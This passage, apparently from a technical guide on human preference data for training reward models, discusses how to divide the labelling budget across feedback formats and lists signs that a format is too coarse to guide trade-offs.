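The right share of the budget for each format depends on the task. If annotators spend ten minutes checking each answer, a payment or a short critique adds little to the total time, so the developer can ask for both on every pair. Ease of use matters more with volunteers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that people in its user studies found comparisons with an "about equal" button slightly easier than reporting strength on a scale, although the scale produced better learning overall. Before committing the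 rest of the budget, the developer could run a pilot with a few hundred labels to measure how long each format takes and how consistently people use it.

### Signs that a format is too coarse

A developer can look for these signs that more labels will not help:

- Two people who need different decisions would send identical feedback. The developer can check this before collecting anything by writing down two such people, like the hospital and the greeting-card company, and filling in the form for each.
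- Annotators give the same answer when asked again, yet the system still makes bad trade-offs. If they had contradicted themselves, noise would be a likelier cause.
- Many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale, and critiques describe large differences between answers with the same score.
- Annotators often press "no preference" or "cannot say" when they have the option, but the main dataset contains only forced choices.
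- The best decision changes when the developer replaces the logistic curve with a bell curve, or changes the points for "much better", although both versions fit the labels equally well.
- The reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer, but not which of two complete chatbots they prefer after seeing both make their usual mistakes.
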